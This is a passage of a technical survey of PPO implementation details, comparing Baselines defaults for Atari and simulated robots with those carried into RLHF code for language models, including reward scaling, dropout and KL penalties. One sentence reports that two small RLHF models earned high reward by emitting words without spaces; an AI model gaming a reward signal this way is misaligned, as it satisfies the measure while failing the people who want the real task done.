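| Continuous control (9) | Gaussian actions; one standard deviation for all states; independent action components; separate networks; action clipping; observation normalization; observation clipping; reward scaling; reward clipping |
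| LSTM (5) | Initial weights; memory that starts at zero; memory reset at episode ends; minibatches in time order; memory rebuilt during training |
| Multi-discrete actions (1) | Independent action components |

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that carries memory from one step to the next. Multi-discrete actions consist of several choices made at once, such as a direction and a button. The catalog's example is OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, whose four choices have 30, 4, 189 and 81 options, or 1,837,080 combinations. PPO treats the choices as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so the network needs only 304 outputs, one per option.

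The list covers more than code-level optimizations. It includes GAE and the clipped objective, which are part of the published algorithm, and measurements that do not affect training. For each category after the first, Huang and colleagues compared their program with Baselines on three environments, with three seeds each, and the learning curves matched closely.

### Segments that cross episode boundaries

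Huang and colleagues call it a common mistake to write PPO so that it plays one episode, learns from it and starts the next, as a newcomer might. The program then has to evaluate the network separately for every step of every game. It also has to keep each whole episode in memory, and a single StarCraft II match can last 100,000 steps.

Baselines instead runs N copies of the environment for exactly M steps each. If a game ends at step 40 of 128, the program resets it and fills the other 88 steps with the next game. If a game is still running at step 128, the program trains on the steps collected so far, uses the critic's prediction in place of the rewards that would come later, and continues the same game in the next batch.

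One segment can therefore contain parts of several episodes, and GAE must not add up errors across the gap. The code handles this with a flag d, which equals 1 if the episode ended at step t and 0 otherwise:

δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − d)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − d)Âₜ₊₁

Without the flag, the move that lost one game would get credit for the promising start of the next.

Using more parallel environments shortens each segment, which lowered scores in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues object that wall-clock time matters more than the number of steps. The Brax simulator trains usable robot policies in about a minute with 2,048 environments and segments of only 20 steps.

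### Time limits

Many environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot is still walking. Baselines sets the done flag d in this case too, as if the robot had fallen.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could walk forever. With γ = 0.99, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the code treats the time limit as a real ending, full returns give the critic a target of 1 for the last state and 9.6 for the state ten steps from the limit. Because the observations don't include the time, these states may look the same to the critic as states halfway through the episode, so it can only learn an average of the conflicting targets.

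*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) proposed two remedies, depending on the task. If the task really ends at the limit, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. A Hopper trained this way learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the program should add the critic's prediction for the last state, as it does at the end of an unfinished segment.

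They tested the second remedy with the Baselines PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, using ten seeds. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps and test episodes up to a million. The corrected version clearly beat the standard one on both robots. With training episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Andrychowicz and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference. Their limit was 1,000 steps, which makes the error smaller. In the example above, the average target over an episode falls from 100 to about 90 with a 1,000-step limit, but to 69 with a 300-step limit. The study also tested on episodes of the usual length, so a robot lost no reward if it could not continue past the limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) does report significant gains on Ant and HalfCheetah with the same 1,000-step limit. Its formula uses a critic that predicts the value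 of each action, which PPO's critic does not, so the result may not apply to PPO.

The fix is easy to get wrong in code with parallel environments. Each environment resets itself as soon as an episode ends, so the next observation is the first one of a new episode. The program has to save the old episode's final state separately to use the critic's prediction for it. Huang and colleagues think PPO should make this correction, but they left it out because Baselines also leaves it out.

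### Shuffling and stored actions

For each pass over the data, Baselines shuffles the timesteps and splits them into minibatches, so each timestep is used exactly once. Huang and colleagues name two common mistakes. One is to use the whole batch for each update, which on the robot tasks would mean 10 gradient updates per batch instead of 320. The other is to draw each minibatch independently at random. With 32 minibatches of 64 drawn from 2,048 timesteps, the chance of missing a given timestep in one pass is (1 − 1/32)³², or 36 percent. Over ten passes, a timestep would be used ten times on average, with a standard deviation of about three.

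For an LSTM, whose memory depends on the order of the steps, the program instead assigns whole environments to minibatches and keeps each environment's steps in sequence.

Robot actions present another trap. Suppose the allowed range is −1 to 1, the policy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it samples 1.4. Baselines sends 1.0 to the simulator but stores 1.4 for training, because 1.4 is the value that the policy actually sampled. If a program computed the old probability from 1.4 and the new one from a stored 1.0, the ratio would start at

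exp((1.8² − 1²)/2) ≈ 3.1

although the policy had not changed at all. The clip would then act on differences that have nothing to do with learning.

To catch this kind of bug, Huang and colleagues recommend checking that every probability ratio equals exactly 1 in the first minibatch of the first pass. They also found that the estimated KL divergence usually stays below 0.02 in a working program, so a much larger value suggests an error.

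### Lost lives

Atari code usually runs the game through a series of wrappers, small programs that change what the agent sees or how the game responds. One wrapper marks the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. This practice dates back to the deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 algorithm that made Atari a standard test.

The wrapper makes the learning signal for losing a life much more negative. Suppose the critic predicts 5 points before the player loses a life and 4.8 after, because the player still has lives left. If no points are scored on that step, the one-step error without the wrapper is 0.99 × 4.8 − 5, or about −0.25. With the wrapper, the value after the lost life is set to zero, so the error is −5.

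*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare et al., 2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, rather than whenever the agent loses a life, so that agents would use as little game-specific information as possible. It also cited earlier evidence that using the loss-of-life signal can lower scores. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra et al., 2018) compared the two rules over five runs and found that the choice can change reported scores dramatically. Ending episodes at the loss of a life helped in some simpler games, and the choice had a smaller effect on DQN than on a newer algorithm.

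Agents trained with the life signal normally still play full games when tested, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) notes for DQN and two of its successors. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a variant in which the agent is told when it loses a life but the episode continues, and concluded that scores with and without this information are not comparable. This evidence shows that the setting must be reported, but it does not show whether the setting helps PPO, because it all comes from DQN and related algorithms.

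### Details that matter and details copied for fidelity

Huang and colleagues ran no ablations of the full list. They wanted to reproduce Baselines exactly, so listing a detail does not mean they recommend it. For the robot tasks, earlier ablations support observation normalization, small initial weights in the policy's last layer and reward scaling. Huang and colleagues kept value clipping and clipped actions to the allowed range, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had got better results without either. Huang and colleagues also copied from Baselines a setting of the Adam optimizer that the PPO paper does not mention.

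There is less evidence for the Atari details. In informal tests, dividing pixel values by 255 was important because without it the first update moved the policy extremely far. Huang and colleagues found no source in the literature for the wrapper that presses "fire" after a reset, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI remembers where it came from. The wrapper is useful because some games stay frozen until the player fires.

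The official PPO implementation lacks some useful details. One is action masking, which sets the probabilities of impossible actions to zero before the agent chooses. Many actions are impossible at any given moment in a real-time strategy game, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which masking was critical for beating all the existing bots in one such game. They also found that separate networks for the policy and critic clearly outperformed the default shared network on simple control tasks.

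### Five libraries on 56 games

Published PPO scores differ because of training time and scoring methods as well as code. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, removed much of this variation by running five PPO implementations themselves, with settings close to those in the PPO paper. They trained five agents with each implementation on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 agents in all. They counted an agent as superhuman if its average score over the last 100 training episodes beat that of a professional human tester.

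With Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, 50 percent of the agents were superhuman, compared with fewer than 15 percent with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's result to a misleading code example in its repository, which explains how it could do so badly despite published Breakout scores of 283 and 400. The low score therefore shows what a user might get by following the example, but not what the library can do. RLlib's developers had not responded, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured it incorrectly.

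The three better implementations performed about equally over all the games, but their average scores differed significantly on nine. Hundal and colleagues found that Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two, which ended them at 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. They retrained Baselines with the same limit. The table shows four of the nine games and the scores Schulman and colleagues reported in 2017.

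| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with limit | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 2,311,815 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | −14.9 |
| ChopperCommand | 5519 | 6057 | 841 | 914 | 3516 |
| Gopher | 1521 | 4946 | 4752 | 5086 | 2933 |

The new limit removed the significant differences on Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis. On Atlantis and DoubleDunk, the 2017 scores resemble those of Baselines without the limit, so the original experiments probably also used long episodes. Hundal and colleagues attribute the effect to training, because without the limit the agent spends more time in a game before it resets. Longer episodes may also account for part of the effect directly, since an agent that survives in Atlantis has more time to collect points and one that is losing at DoubleDunk has more time to fall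 behind. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* had already pointed out in 2019 that the usual Atari standards did not specify a maximum episode length.

The three programs still gave different results on six games. Turning off gradient clipping in all three did not remove the differences, and neither did turning off a feature in Baselines that averages gradients across processes. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL developers later found two more inconsistencies, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping, which might explain the remaining differences.

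Some of the six may be due to chance. In 56 tests at the 5 percent level, about three would be significant even if all the programs were identical. With the threshold corrected for the number of tests (0.05/56, or about 0.0009), four of the original nine games still differ, but only ChopperCommand does after the change to the episode limit. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since both of the other libraries score about six times as high as Baselines.

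Hundal and colleagues also asked whether switching implementations could reverse a published conclusion. They found 23 papers that had treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, and chose to repeat the 2017 study in which Islam and colleagues tested DDPG on HalfCheetah. Using the Stable-Baselines3 version of DDPG and five agents per setting, they again found that a batch size of 128 was better than 64 or 32.

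The other two conclusions changed. The network with layers of 400 and 300 units no longer beat both smaller networks, and did no better than the one with two layers of 100. Unscaled rewards also lost their advantage, and none of the three reward scales was better than the others. Five runs on HalfCheetah are too few to show that the settings are equal, but they do show that the large advantages in the original study depended on its code. Advice about network size or reward scale from one DDPG program may therefore not help someone who uses another.

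## What the first language-model PPO code took from control

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with OpenAI's ppo2 in 2019, so the first PPO code for language models used ppo2's defaults for everything except the discount, the batches and the learning rate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied much the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

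### Two catalogs

Neither paper describes its code in much detail. Huang, Liu and von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reconstructed the 2019 program and listed 20 details: six general ones, three about the reward model and eleven about training the policy. On two writing-style tasks, their version produced nearly the same learning curves as the original.

Huang, Liu and von Werra had less success with summarization. The original program runs only on a machine with eight GPUs of one type, and a run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 at the rental price they quote. The reward went up, but the model overfitted and did not learn to copy sentences from the source text as Ziegler and colleagues' model had. Part of OpenAI's data was also missing, so the comparison was not exact.

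Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) got summarization to work by following the 2020 recipe. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their paper, lists 25 details, from the formatting of the posts to the PPO update. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter models had high reward but had learned to write strings of words without spaces, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time.

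### Robot settings and summarization settings

| Setting | Baselines, simulated robots | N+, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at the start | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ratio clip ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 4 |
| Minibatches per pass | 32 | 1 |
| Batch | 2,048 timesteps | 512 responses |
| Weight of the critic's error | 0.5 | 0.1 |

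**Learning rate.** Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. A robot run of a million timesteps includes about 156,000 gradient steps at an average rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so a weight could move by about 23 if every step pushed it the same way. The N+ runs have about 7,800 steps at an average rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight could move by at most about 0.012. A robot's policy needs large changes because it starts from random weights, but changes that large would ruin a pretrained model.

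The exact learning rate is less well founded than the decision to lower it. Ziegler and colleagues used 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for style and half that for summarization. Stiennon and colleagues chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for a 6.7-billion-parameter one, after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the same rate for all three model sizes to avoid a search.

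With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final score would count for less at early tokens, while each token's own KL penalty would still count in full. For reasons unrelated to the quality of the summary, training would then push the model to stay closer to its initial policy early in the response and, when the score is positive, to end the response sooner.

The drop from ten passes to four comes partly from which settings are compared. Ten is the preset for MuJoCo robots (Hugging Face has a copy). The default in *ppo2.py*, the program's main file, is already four, as is the preset for Atari.

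Minibatch size changed much more. A gradient step for a robot averages over 64 timesteps, while one in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues averages over 1,024 responses of 24 tokens each, or 24,576 tokens. Each response gets only one score, so a large minibatch helps to average out the noise.

The first language-model PPO code used a clip range of 0.2 because that was the program's default. Baselines used a narrower range of 0.1 for Atari, where actions are discrete, as tokens are.

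**GAE λ.** λ stayed at 0.95, but its effect depends on the length of the response. The final score enters GAE through the last one-step error, which reaches a token k steps earlier with weight 0.95ᵏ when γ = 1. For the first token, that weight is 31 percent in a 24-token response and 7 percent in a 53-token one. In a 512-token response it is about 4 in a trillion, so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions during the response.

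In the 2019 program, the critic was an extra output on the policy network, so training the critic also changed the language model. A lower weight on the critic's loss limits the damage. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network for the same reason, which makes the weight much less important.

### What the code kept, dropped and replaced

| Detail in the control code | In the language-model code |
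|---|---|
| Ratio clipping and value clipping | Kept |
| GAE with λ = 0.95 | Kept |
| Advantage normalization in each minibatch | Kept |
| Learning rate that falls linearly to zero | Kept |
| Several shuffled passes over a batch | Kept |
| Observation normalization and clipping | Dropped, because tokens are not measurements |
| Gaussian actions, cut off at the allowed range | Dropped, because the policy gives each token a probability |
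| Orthogonal starting weights for the policy | Dropped in favor of pretrained weights |
| Running reward scale | Replaced by a reward model with a fixed scale, plus optional whitening |
| Entropy bonus | Replaced by the KL penalty |
| Fixed segments that can cut an episode in two | Replaced by whole responses |
| Episode ends at a fall or a time limit | Replaced by an end marker, with a penalty if it is missing |

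The 2019 program sets its reward scale before PPO starts. It collects responses from the starting model, scores them, and computes a gain and an offset that give these scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the offset is −1.5. Unlike the running scale in Baselines, the gain and offset stay the same throughout PPO unless someone retrains the reward model.

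Ziegler and colleagues write that the KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus. The MuJoCo preset had no entropy bonus, while the Atari preset included one with a weight of 0.01.

Language models needed a new rule for ending episodes. A robot's episode ends when the robot falls or time runs out, but a language model has to finish its own text and may reach the length limit first. For the style tasks, the 2019 program always generates 24 tokens, looks for a period from token 16 onward and cuts the text there. A response without one in that range gets a score of −1.

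The N+ version uses an end-of-text token instead of a period. The reward model learns from human preferences only at that token, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless, and the program replaces it with −1. This is a penalty only if finished summaries usually score above −1. Human-written summaries average 0 after an adjustment to the reward model, but one finished summary from the 1-billion-parameter starting model scored −3.4 with the largest reward model, lower than if it had been left unfinished.

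Many of the other new details concern text processing. Programs add padding tokens to short texts so that every row of a batch has the same length, and they often use the end-of-text token as padding. Because training code normally ignores padding, it also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

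### Dropout and the probability ratio

Dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting, sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each training pass and scales up the rest to compensate. Ziegler and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 worked best for their supervised baselines, but they turned dropout off for PPO. Both catalogs list this as a detail to copy. Small control policies seldom use dropout, so the issue rarely came up in robot code.

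PPO computes each token's probability twice, once when it records the old policy and again during the update. With dropout on, the two passes zero out different units, so the probabilities differ even if no weight has changed.

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens. Four units each add 0.5 to the first token's logit, the number that the network turns into a probability, and the second token's logit is 0. Without dropout, the second token has a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the program divides the surviving units by 0.9:

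| | Units that survive | First token's logit | Second token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 4 | 2.0/0.9 = 2.22 | 0.098 |
| New policy, same weights | 3 | 1.5/0.9 = 1.67 | 0.159 |

If the policy had picked the second token, its ratio would be 0.159/0.098, or 1.62, before any learning, far outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. With a positive advantage, the clip would discard the token's gradient. With a negative advantage, the gradient would be 62 percent too large. The more likely token would be affected much less, because its ratio is 0.93.

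Dropout also distorts the KL penalty. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the log ratio between them should be 0. If the reference model runs without dropout, the log ratio for the second token in this example is ln(0.159/0.119), or 0.29, so the program applies a penalty even though the policy has not changed.

The earlier catalog of 37 details recommends checking that every ratio equals 1 in the first minibatch, which would expose this error. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues explain the problem but do not compare runs with and without dropout, so it is unclear how much harm it does in practice. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) used nearly the same PPO settings for Reddit summaries and lists a dropout rate of 0.1 for the policy. That dropout applies only to a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model,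 so it should disturb the probabilities much less.

Sampling temperature can cause a related mismatch. The 2019 program divides the logits by 0.7 before it samples, which makes likely tokens more likely. It has to do the same when it computes probabilities for training. At this temperature, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two tokens become 0.77 and 0.23. In an informal test, Huang, Liu and von Werra left the division out of the training step. The KL divergence rose faster than it should have, and performance got worse.

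### Which settings anyone tested on language models

The catalogs show that the inherited settings work together, but give little evidence that any one is necessary. The N+ paper reports one PPO ablation, in which whitening the rewards made the summaries shorter and less preferred. Stiennon and colleagues tested their separate critic network. They also found that storing the weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision improved reinforcement learning, a choice nobody had needed to consider for networks with 64 units per layer.

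In later experiments on the two clips, the ratio clip mattered mainly when a program made several updates per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues beat PPO with a plain policy gradient that used λ = 1, but their method also dropped the probability ratio, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of λ.

In the two OpenAI papers and the two catalogs, the only support for the other kept details (the four passes, the linear decay and the advantage normalization) is precedent. An obvious reason is the amount of compute needed to test them. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. At that rate, an ablation like that of Engstrom and colleagues, with 16 combinations and five seeds, would have taken about 70 GPU-years, even without a search over learning rates.

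### Current library defaults

| Setting | N+ | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling | 1 × 10⁻⁶, constant |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Ratio clip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value clip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Passes × minibatches | 4 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 1 × 4 |
| KL penalty in the reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | off |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

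TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models. According to its *PPO Trainer* documentation page, the implementation follows the N+ catalog. Nearly all the defaults match, though Adam's ε is an exception. The default response length is 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written summary of a Reddit post in the N+ training data, so responses on other tasks will be cut off at that length unless the user changes the setting. Swift, another training library, uses the same values as N+ for γ, λ, both clips and the KL penalty.

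TRL recommends subtracting a constant from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. This prevents a response from avoiding a very low score by being unfinished, but the result still depends on the reward model's score for a kind of text it wasn't trained to score. TRL now keeps PPO in its "experimental" section.

A third library, OpenRLHF, also lets users switch between PPO and other algorithms with one setting. Its *RL Training Guide* lists the alternatives as GRPO, Dr. GRPO and three variants of the plain policy gradient. Its *Common CLI Options* lists γ and λ as adjustable, without default values.

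The verl library has moved further from the 2019 recipe. In verl's *Config Explanation* (2026), the default data are GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the reward model is off. The KL penalty is off too, perhaps because a program that checks answers stays reliable when the writing style drifts. Setting λ to 1 makes sense for verl's default limit of 512 tokens, because with a lower λ little of the final score would reach the early tokens directly.

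The program still takes four gradient steps per batch, as the 2019 code did, but uses the data differently. It splits 1,024 prompts into four minibatches of 256 and uses each once, whereas the N+ version goes over the whole batch four times. Only the first minibatch is sure to start with every ratio at 1, because the policy has changed by the time the program reaches the others.

Two of verl's features change how it treats the ratio. The first is a second clip for actions with negative advantages, where PPO's ordinary clip sets no limit on large ratios. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 50, the ordinary objective is −100. verl's default constant of 3.0, listed in its *训练配置参数与指标说明*, stops the objective at −6 and removes the gradient beyond that point. The second feature is an optional correction for the mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model.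 This mismatch distorts the ratio much as dropout does.

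## Reward scaling, reward clipping and advantage normalization

Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it can affect whether PPO finds that policy. OpenAI's Baselines library handles reward size differently for Atari games and simulated robots, and most PPO implementations also rescale the advantages. RLHF code inherited some of these practices. But a language model's reward includes a KL penalty, so rescaling can also change how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

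### The sign of the reward in Atari

For Atari, Baselines replaces each reward with its sign, which is 1 for a gain in points, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. DQN had clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect because the games award whole points. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists high scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Taking signs puts the games' rewards on a similar scale, so one learning rate can work for all of them.

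Replacing each reward with its sign hides how much each event is worth, so the agent is trained to maximize the number of scoring events, although benchmark tables report points. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but both give a training reward of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the ghost. Breakout has the same problem on a smaller scale, since bricks in the top rows are worth 7 points and those in the bottom rows 1. Pong is unaffected because its rewards are already 1 and −1.

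Replacing rewards with their signs can also make a game easier to learn. Sullivan and colleagues point out that this gives small, frequent rewards the same weight as large, rare ones, so the agent effectively receives feedback more often. Without this change, the 10 points for a pellet would have little effect on learning compared with the 1,600 for a ghost.

### The running scale for robots

A walking robot earns a slightly different reward at each step, mostly for its speed, so signs would throw away nearly all the information. Baselines divides the rewards instead. Engstrom and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode:

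1. Keep a running sum R that starts at 0. At each step, multiply it by the discount factor and add the new reward: Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ.
2. Add Rₜ to a running record of the mean and standard deviation of all the sums so far.
3. Divide the reward rₜ by that standard deviation and pass the result on to training.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 10, 0 and 20, this gives:

| Step | Reward | Running sum | Standard deviation of the sums | Scaled reward |
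|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 28.1 | 8.78 | 2.28 |

If every reward is 100 times larger, the sums are 1000, 900 and 2810, their standard deviation is 878, and the third reward still becomes 2.28. The first step would divide by zero, so a program has to use an arbitrary starting variance or add a small constant.

The procedure uses the standard deviation of a discounted sum because the critic predicts discounted sums. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step. The rewards have a standard deviation of zero, but with γ = 0.99 their running discounted sum climbs from 1 toward 100. This sum covers past rewards and the critic's target covers future ones, but the two are usually similar in size. Dividing the rewards by the running sum's standard deviation therefore brings the critic's targets to a scale of roughly 1.

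The program divides rewards but doesn't subtract their mean, so positive rewards stay positive. If a walking robot earned 2 per step on average, subtracting the mean would turn a reward of 1.5 into −0.5. A robot that could do no better would then gain by falling over and ending the episode.

After the division, Baselines also clips the rewards. Reward scaling was one of the three optimizations that mattered in Engstrom and colleagues' ablation, but their tables of settings suggest that its exact form matters less or depends on the task. PPO used the running sum and a clip at ±10 on every task. For PPO-NoClip, the tuned settings normalized by the rewards themselves on Walker2d and Hopper, with clips at ±30 and ±2.5 respectively.

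Because the record keeps growing, the same reward can have different scaled values at different points in training. If the standard deviation of the sums rises from 8.78 to 40 as the robot improves, the scaled value of a reward of 20 falls from 2.28 to 0.5, and the critic's predictions must be adjusted to the new scale. This may be why Hsu and colleagues could use a constant scale without losing performance.

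### Why scale matters mainly to the critic

Most PPO programs normalize advantages in each minibatch by subtracting their mean m and dividing by their standard deviation s. If the rewards and the critic's predictions are all 100 times larger, so are the advantages, and the factor cancels:

(100Â − 100m) / (100s) = (Â − m) / s

With advantage normalization, the policy receives the same update if all rewards and value estimates are multiplied by the same positive constant. DDPG has no such step, which may be one reason Henderson and colleagues found it so sensitive to reward scale.

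But the critic has to learn to predict values 100 times larger. A new critic's predictions start near 0, and they now have to reach 10,000 instead of 100. Adam's steps don't grow with the gradient, so this takes much longer. Until thepredictions get there, they remove little of the noise from the advantages.

The problem is worse in Atari programs, where the policy and the critic usually share a network. The critic's gradient grows with its errors, while advantage normalization keeps the policy's gradient the same size. Suppose the policy's part has a norm of 0.1 and the critic's part grows from 0.4 to 40. Baselines caps the overall norm at 0.5, so it shrinks both parts about 80-fold, and the policy's part falls to about 0.001. Adam can restore the overall size of the step, but the critic still dominates the updates to the shared weights.

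Reward scaling prevents this by keeping the critic's targets small. Its effect on the policy overlaps with that of advantage normalization, which fits Gronauer and colleagues' finding that normalizing advantages helped only when they did not also scale rewards.

### PopArt and symlog

If reward scale is mainly a problem for the critic, a program can leave the rewards unchanged and rescale the critic's targets. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) introduced a method for this called PopArt, which keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network learns to predict each target y in its normalized form, (y − μ)/σ, and the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ to get a prediction in game points.

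Each time μ and σ change, every prediction would change as well. Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 10, and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, so the prediction is 5 points. If the agent then discovers a much richer part of the game and the statistics move to μ = 20 and σ = 50, the same output would mean 45 points. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

w′ = wσ/σ′, b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

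The output for that state becomes −0.3, so the value estimate is still 50 × (−0.3) + 20 = 5. PopArt stands for "preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets".

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games, using unclipped rewards and Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. It did at least as well as the version with clipped rewards on 32 of them. The gain in score was modest, but the agent learned from the games' actual points, and nobody had to choose a scale for each game. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the form of PopArt closest to PPO, value normalization, which also rescales the critic's targets. They found it crucial on two robots and harmful on a third.

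Sullivan and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind of remedy with PPO itself. They took five techniques from DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and had done well on many benchmarks with a single set of settings, and added them to CleanRL's PPO:

| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Symlog predictions | The critic learns sign(y) × ln(\|y\| + 1) in place of the return y |
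| Twohot encoding | The critic spreads its prediction over 255 bins and learns by classification |
| Critic regularizer | Pulls the critic toward a moving average of its own outputs |
| Percentile scaling | Divides advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns |
| Unimix | Chooses a random action 1 percent of the time |

Symlog barely changes numbers near zero and strongly compresses large ones. It turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3. The program reverses the transformation before computing advantages.

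On 57 Atari games with three seeds each, the five techniques together made little difference when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did much worse, and the techniques recovered most of the loss but still did slightly worse than simple reward clipping. Symlog was by far the most important technique. Because it acts only on the critic and the baseline program already normalized advantages, this is good evidence that large rewards harm PPO through the critic. CleanRL's default settings also include value clipping with a limit of 0.1, which is far more restrictive when returns are in the thousands and may explain some of the harm.

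Twohot encoding hurt performance in nearly every test, perhaps because of the range it needed. To cover unclipped Atari returns without symlog, Sullivan and colleagues had to spread 255 bins from −15,000 to 15,000. Each bin was about 118 points wide, which is more than the entire range of possible Pong scores, from −21 to 21.

They also tested the techniques on 35 robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns always lie between 0 and 1000. None improved on plain PPO, and symlog and twohot made it worse. Rescaling seems to help mainly when rewards are badly scaled.

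### The score and the KL penalty

Reward models produce well-scaled scores. In the N+ paper, Huang and colleagues report standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9 on validation data, a range that a critic should handle without trouble. The difficulty in RLHF is that the reward combines the score with a KL penalty, and a program can rescale one without the other.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the program divides them by it, with β = 0.05. For a whole response, the reward is now

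score/2 − 0.05 × KL = ½ × (score − 0.1 × KL)

where KL is the sum of the log ratios over the response. The factor of ½ in front has little effect, since it applies to everything. But inside the brackets, the penalty has doubled. Training behaves as if β were 0.1, although the settings file still says 0.05.

The same setting would also mean different things for different reward models. If the N+ program had divided each score by the standard deviation on validation data, β = 0.05 would have become:

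| Size of reward model | Standard deviation of scores | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.083 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.36 | 0.068 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.91 | 0.096 |

A comparison of model sizes would then have been confounded by differences in the effective penalty. Huang and colleagues avoided this by only shifting the scores, so that human-written summaries average 0. Ziegler and colleagues did divide the scores, but they fixed the divisor before PPO started, so β at least kept the same meaning within a run. With a running standard deviation, the effective β drifts as the model's responses change.

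Adding a constant to the scores is nearly harmless here, unlike for the walking robot. Each response gets exactly one score, so every response's total changes by the same amount, however long it is. The exception is an unfinished response, whose score is fixed at −1. That becomes a harsher penalty if the other scores rise and a milder one if they fall.

### Whitening the reward of every token

The 2019 program had a second, optional way to rescale rewards. After combining the score with the per-token KL penalties, it could whiten the rewards of all tokens in a minibatch together. The function subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ and, for rewards, adds the mean back:

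r′ = (r − μ)/σ + μ = r/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ)

(The N+ paper's text describes the switch for restoring the mean the wrong way round, but the code it prints is clear.)

The first term on the right, r/σ, scales the score and the penalty equally, so β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the score. The second term adds the same amount to every token's reward, so it favors or penalizes longer responses, depending on its sign.

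The N+ paper gives an example of a response that scores 4.5 on its last token and has small KL penalties on the others. If the response has 30 tokens, each with a penalty of 0.02, the rewards sum to 3.9, with mean μ = 0.13 and standard deviation σ = 0.81. The second term is then 0.13 × (1 − 1/0.81), or about −0.03 per token. The reward for each token before the last falls from −0.02 to −0.056, and the KL penalty accounts for less than half of the new value.

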